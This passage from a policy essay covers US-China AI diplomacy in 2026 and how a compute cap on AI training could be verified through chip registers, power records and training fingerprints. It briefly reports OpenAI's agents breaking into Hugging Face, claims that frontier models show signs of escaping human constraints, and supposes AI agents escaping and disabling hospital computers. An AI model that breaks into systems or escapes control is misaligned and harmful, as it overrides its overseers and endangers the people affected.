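President Trump ruled out a slowdown on 26 September, the day after Chinese President Xi Jinping ended a state visit. The United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), and he compared fears about AI to hoaxes. He also opposed working with China on the technology, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." This position would be a problem for any verified agreement, because inspections require openness from both sides.

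Three days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies made a voluntary safety commitment at the White House, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objected that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. China could not rely on such a promise, since even the US government has no way to enforce it.

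Trump made conflicting statements about AI regulation in November. On the 19th he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he granted that AI had "some bad elements", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that he also vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The only specific example came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said the two leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By "guardrails" Trump probably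 meant narrow rules like this one on how people use AI, not limits on developing it.

### Beijing

Chinese officials speak more openly than the White House about losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi telling a Shanghai conference in July that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations wanted humanity to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants an international halt and chose encouraging quotations, but it cites the speeches.

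The most striking warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival. The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

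The essay does not call for a slowdown. It criticises export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations, and it wants cooperation to start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Limits on computing power would come late in that order. Zhong Yan (2026) was more explicit in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary published on the journal's website after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The commentary argued for speeding up governance during development, and certainly not for refusing to develop AI.

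When Amodei called for pacing in September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The harsher phrase "Cold War playbook" came from an editorial in a state-backed newspaper, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Some coverage, including TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026), attributed the phrase to Beijing, but a newspaper editorial doesn't commit the government to a position.

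Amodei made his slowdown proposal easy for Chinese critics to attack. The same essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, as Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's reply as an answer to that request. China has therefore rejected a slowdown paired with a plan to keep it behind, but nobody knows how it would respond to an equal limit on both countries.

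China does have its own worries about AI. That same weekend, its minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). That fear could make a government want to control AI, though perhaps it would care more about what models say than how capable they become.

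### The incident channel

Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that it would cover AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

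Five days later the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two statements and compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said the leaders agreed on the term "SI", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

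The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose AI agents escape from an American company and disable hospital computers in China. Chinese officials might take this for an attack, and American officials could quickly call to explain that it was an accident and how to stop the agents. But the channel doesn't limit what either country may build, and a government that wants to hide an incident can choose not to call.

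*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in November Bessent said the dialogue should also include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new US curbs on AI chips were straining relations at the same time.

### Everyone else

The European Union has chosen a conditional framework. Its AI Act lets the Commission take a dangerous model off the European market but does not provide for a general halt. Zhong Yan complained that the EU's strictness holds back innovation and that the United States pays too little attention to safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked leaders for guardrails in his last address to the General Assembly.

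Most other countries have no frontier developer to restrain. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. A pause would affect the rest of the world little now, apart from delaying benefits, but those countries also have little say in whether one happens. Some may doubt the companies' motives. Krasodomski's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), written for the British think tank Chatham House, urged readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to use it as an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate the rivalry with China.

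### How to check a compute limit

Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ operations per training run. Their draft relies heavily on verification because the United States and China don't trust each other. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. One chip would need about 29,000 days to reach the cap, and 1,000 chips would need about 29 days.

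Inspectors would start by counting chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build, so officials at a few factories could register nearly every new chip. Owners would report each sale, move or failure, and inspectors would ask to see a random sample. If a country had a million registered chips and had secretly moved 20,000 of them, a sample of 200 would have a 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, chance of including at least one missing chip. But a sample can't reveal chips that nobody registered, such as those already smuggled. China also makes AI chips, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

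The next step is to find the data centres. Owners declare each site, its chips and its power supply, and inspectors compare the declarations with the chip register, electricity records and satellite images before visiting. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. To train the trillion-weight model described earlier in 100 days, a company would need about 35,000 such chips and nearly 50 megawatts, as much as a large town uses. Power use on that scale is hard to hide, but 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory, and could reach the cap in a month. Inspectors would have to find even smaller sites if the cap were lower.

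Inspectors then have to confirm what the chips are used for. This is the hardest step, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that serve customers can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors could therefore tell the two apart by measuring the traffic between machines, without reading it. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers.

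A more exact method is to have the company record a fingerprint of the model at regular points in training. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if any weight changes. Inspectors choose a few stretches of training at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trust, and check whether the fingerprints match. A match confirms what happened in the declared run, but inspectors would also need evidence that no other job ran on the same chips. They would have to get it without learning how the company trains its models, or the inspections would help its rivals.

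Finally, people may report what inspectors miss. A secret project needs many engineers, and an agreement could offer them a confidential line to the inspectors, protection from dismissal and prosecution, and a safe place to live abroad. He Jiankui's case is a reason for caution, since about 60 people outside his study knew about it or suspected it, and none stopped it. Engineers would need to know whom to tell and believe that reporting would make a difference. Legal protection at home would also do little to help them if the government is running the secret project.

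| Task | Available now | Needs more research or agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Serial numbers, sales records, random checks | Tracing old and smuggled chips; chips that reliably report their own location |
| Find data centres | Satellite images, power records, site visits | Finding small or disguised sites |
| Confirm use | Switching chips off; auditors who read job logs | Proving what ran without exposing company secrets |
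| Hear about secret work | Reporting lines, interviews, spying | Protecting people whose own government is cheating |

Each method in the middle column has been used in other industries or in arms control, but no two rival powers have combined them to check AI training. A complete halt would be the easiest limit to check, because inspectors could seal the chips or confirm that they were off. Most proposals would let companies keep serving customers during a halt, so someone would still have to check what the chips are doing.

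### Better algorithms erode the limit

If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, as estimated earlier, a fixed cap will allow more capable systems each year. To hold the permitted level of ability constant, members would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ operations to about 3.7 × 10²² within three years.

The same trend makes small hidden sites more dangerous. A site with 1,000 H100s would need about nine and a half years to train the trillion-weight model, so at first it would hardly matter. After three years of improvements in algorithms, it could train an equally capable model in about four months.

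The draft agreement would also restrict research on algorithms. But a few researchers can develop a new method with a modest number of chips, so inspectors who count chips could miss it. Scher and colleagues accept that new ways of developing AI could make their agreement less effective. To address this problem in their domestic limits, Lifland and colleagues suggest that the government measure what the best models can do, using a combined score from many tests, and tighten the computing limits if the score rises too fast. Some of the tests would be private so that companies could not prepare for them. An international version would need both governments to accept the score, and each would have to let outsiders test its unreleased models.

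### Who should go first?

Supporters of restraint disagree about whether domestic rules should come before an international deal. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that in reality it might be better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad as early as possible. The US government could start without persuading a foreign partner, auditors would gain experience inside American companies, and most of the same limits could later apply internationally.

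Others think one country's limits can't last. John Strand, a security consultant interviewed by TechRadar, said restrictions would struggle until China, the United States and the major developers negotiated together. He may be right about a long slowdown, but that is a weak reason to do nothing in the meantime. An international deal takes time, and talks on a single global technical standard often last years, according to *Qiushi*'s essay. A domestic limit doesn't have to last a decade to be useful, since it could give a government a tested system of audits to offer in negotiations.

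The coalition Scher and colleagues propose would not need every country to join. If the two leading AI powers and the places that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment all joined, a country outside would struggle to buy enough chips for a frontier model. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but admit the political will did not exist.

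The part of an AI pause that depends on chip supply is especially difficult. China objects to export controls and to exclusive clubs of countries, although it might object less if it helped run one. Bessent and his Chinese counterparts left chip controls out of the September talks, probably to make agreement easier. A coalition of only democratic countries would be easier to form, but China would see it as another attempt to hold it back, and China has the chips and engineers to continue developing AI outside the coalition.

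Domestic rules look like the best starting point, as long as foreigners can easily observe them. For example, China could check a ban on large new training clusters from outside more easily than an audit of research jobs in California. If China made no similar move, Congress could drop the rules before the United States lost much of its lead.

### Lost leads, outsiders and secret projects

Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", and TechRadar reports that he thinks a slowdown would let China catch up quickly. This objection is weaker the more China's progress depends on copying US work. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a US slowdown would slow China too, but that effect shrinks as Chinese research becomes more original. Equal limits on both countries, with good checks, would answer the objection better than relying on China to keep copying, but inspections might harm the leading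 country more, since it has more secrets to lose.

A country that stays outside an agreement could attract companies that want to keep developing frontier AI. Cutting off its supply of new chips would limit these companies, but they could still use chips already in the country or rent others over the internet. Members would also need to stop foreign customers from renting their data centres for forbidden training, which means checking who the customers are and what they run.

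Secret projects are the most serious objection. The numbers above suggest that soon after a cap begins, a cheat with a few thousand hidden chips is far from the frontier, and one with tens of thousands is fairly easy to find. But verification that works in the first year may not be good enough in the fifth.

### A pause or common conditions?

Governments will probably find it easier to agree on common conditions than on a pause. The United States and China already plan to exchange testing practices, which requires neither to give anything up, but this is a long way from a shared standard. Qing Yuan insists on each country's right to choose how it regulates, and writes that countries lack a basis for recognising one another's audits. Governments might agree that models should be "safe" and then apply the word quite differently. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would leave less room for differing interpretations.

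A country could write either a pause or a set of conditions into law. A pause needs only a short statute that forbids training above a limit until a stated date, and some governments could probably impose one by decree. Conditions take longer to write because the law has to set tests, appoint reviewers and provide for appeals. But Europe and several American states have already passed laws of this type, so their legislators would be extending existing rules. For heritable editing, 75 countries adopted some form of ban without a global treaty, but few people in those countries wanted to do what the bans covered. AI companies would fight a pause much harder, and their money and customers would help them.

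A pause is much easier to check across borders than a shared set of conditions. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without deciding whether a model is safe. Under shared conditions, they would have to judge another country's safety evidence, and might need to examine its best models. One option from Lifland and colleagues is a ceiling on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month, which would allow up to about 11% over a year. American and Chinese assessors could disagree about whether the same model is under that ceiling, and they would have no neutral measurement to settle it.

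Some conditions avoid this problem because they concern actions rather than judgements. Inspectors can check whether a company ran a required test, kept a model off the internet during training, or reported an escape within three days. Governments could agree on a few such conditions now and include the incident channel among them. If each side promptly reported its accidents, even embarrassing ones, the other would have some reason to believe its later declarations about chips.
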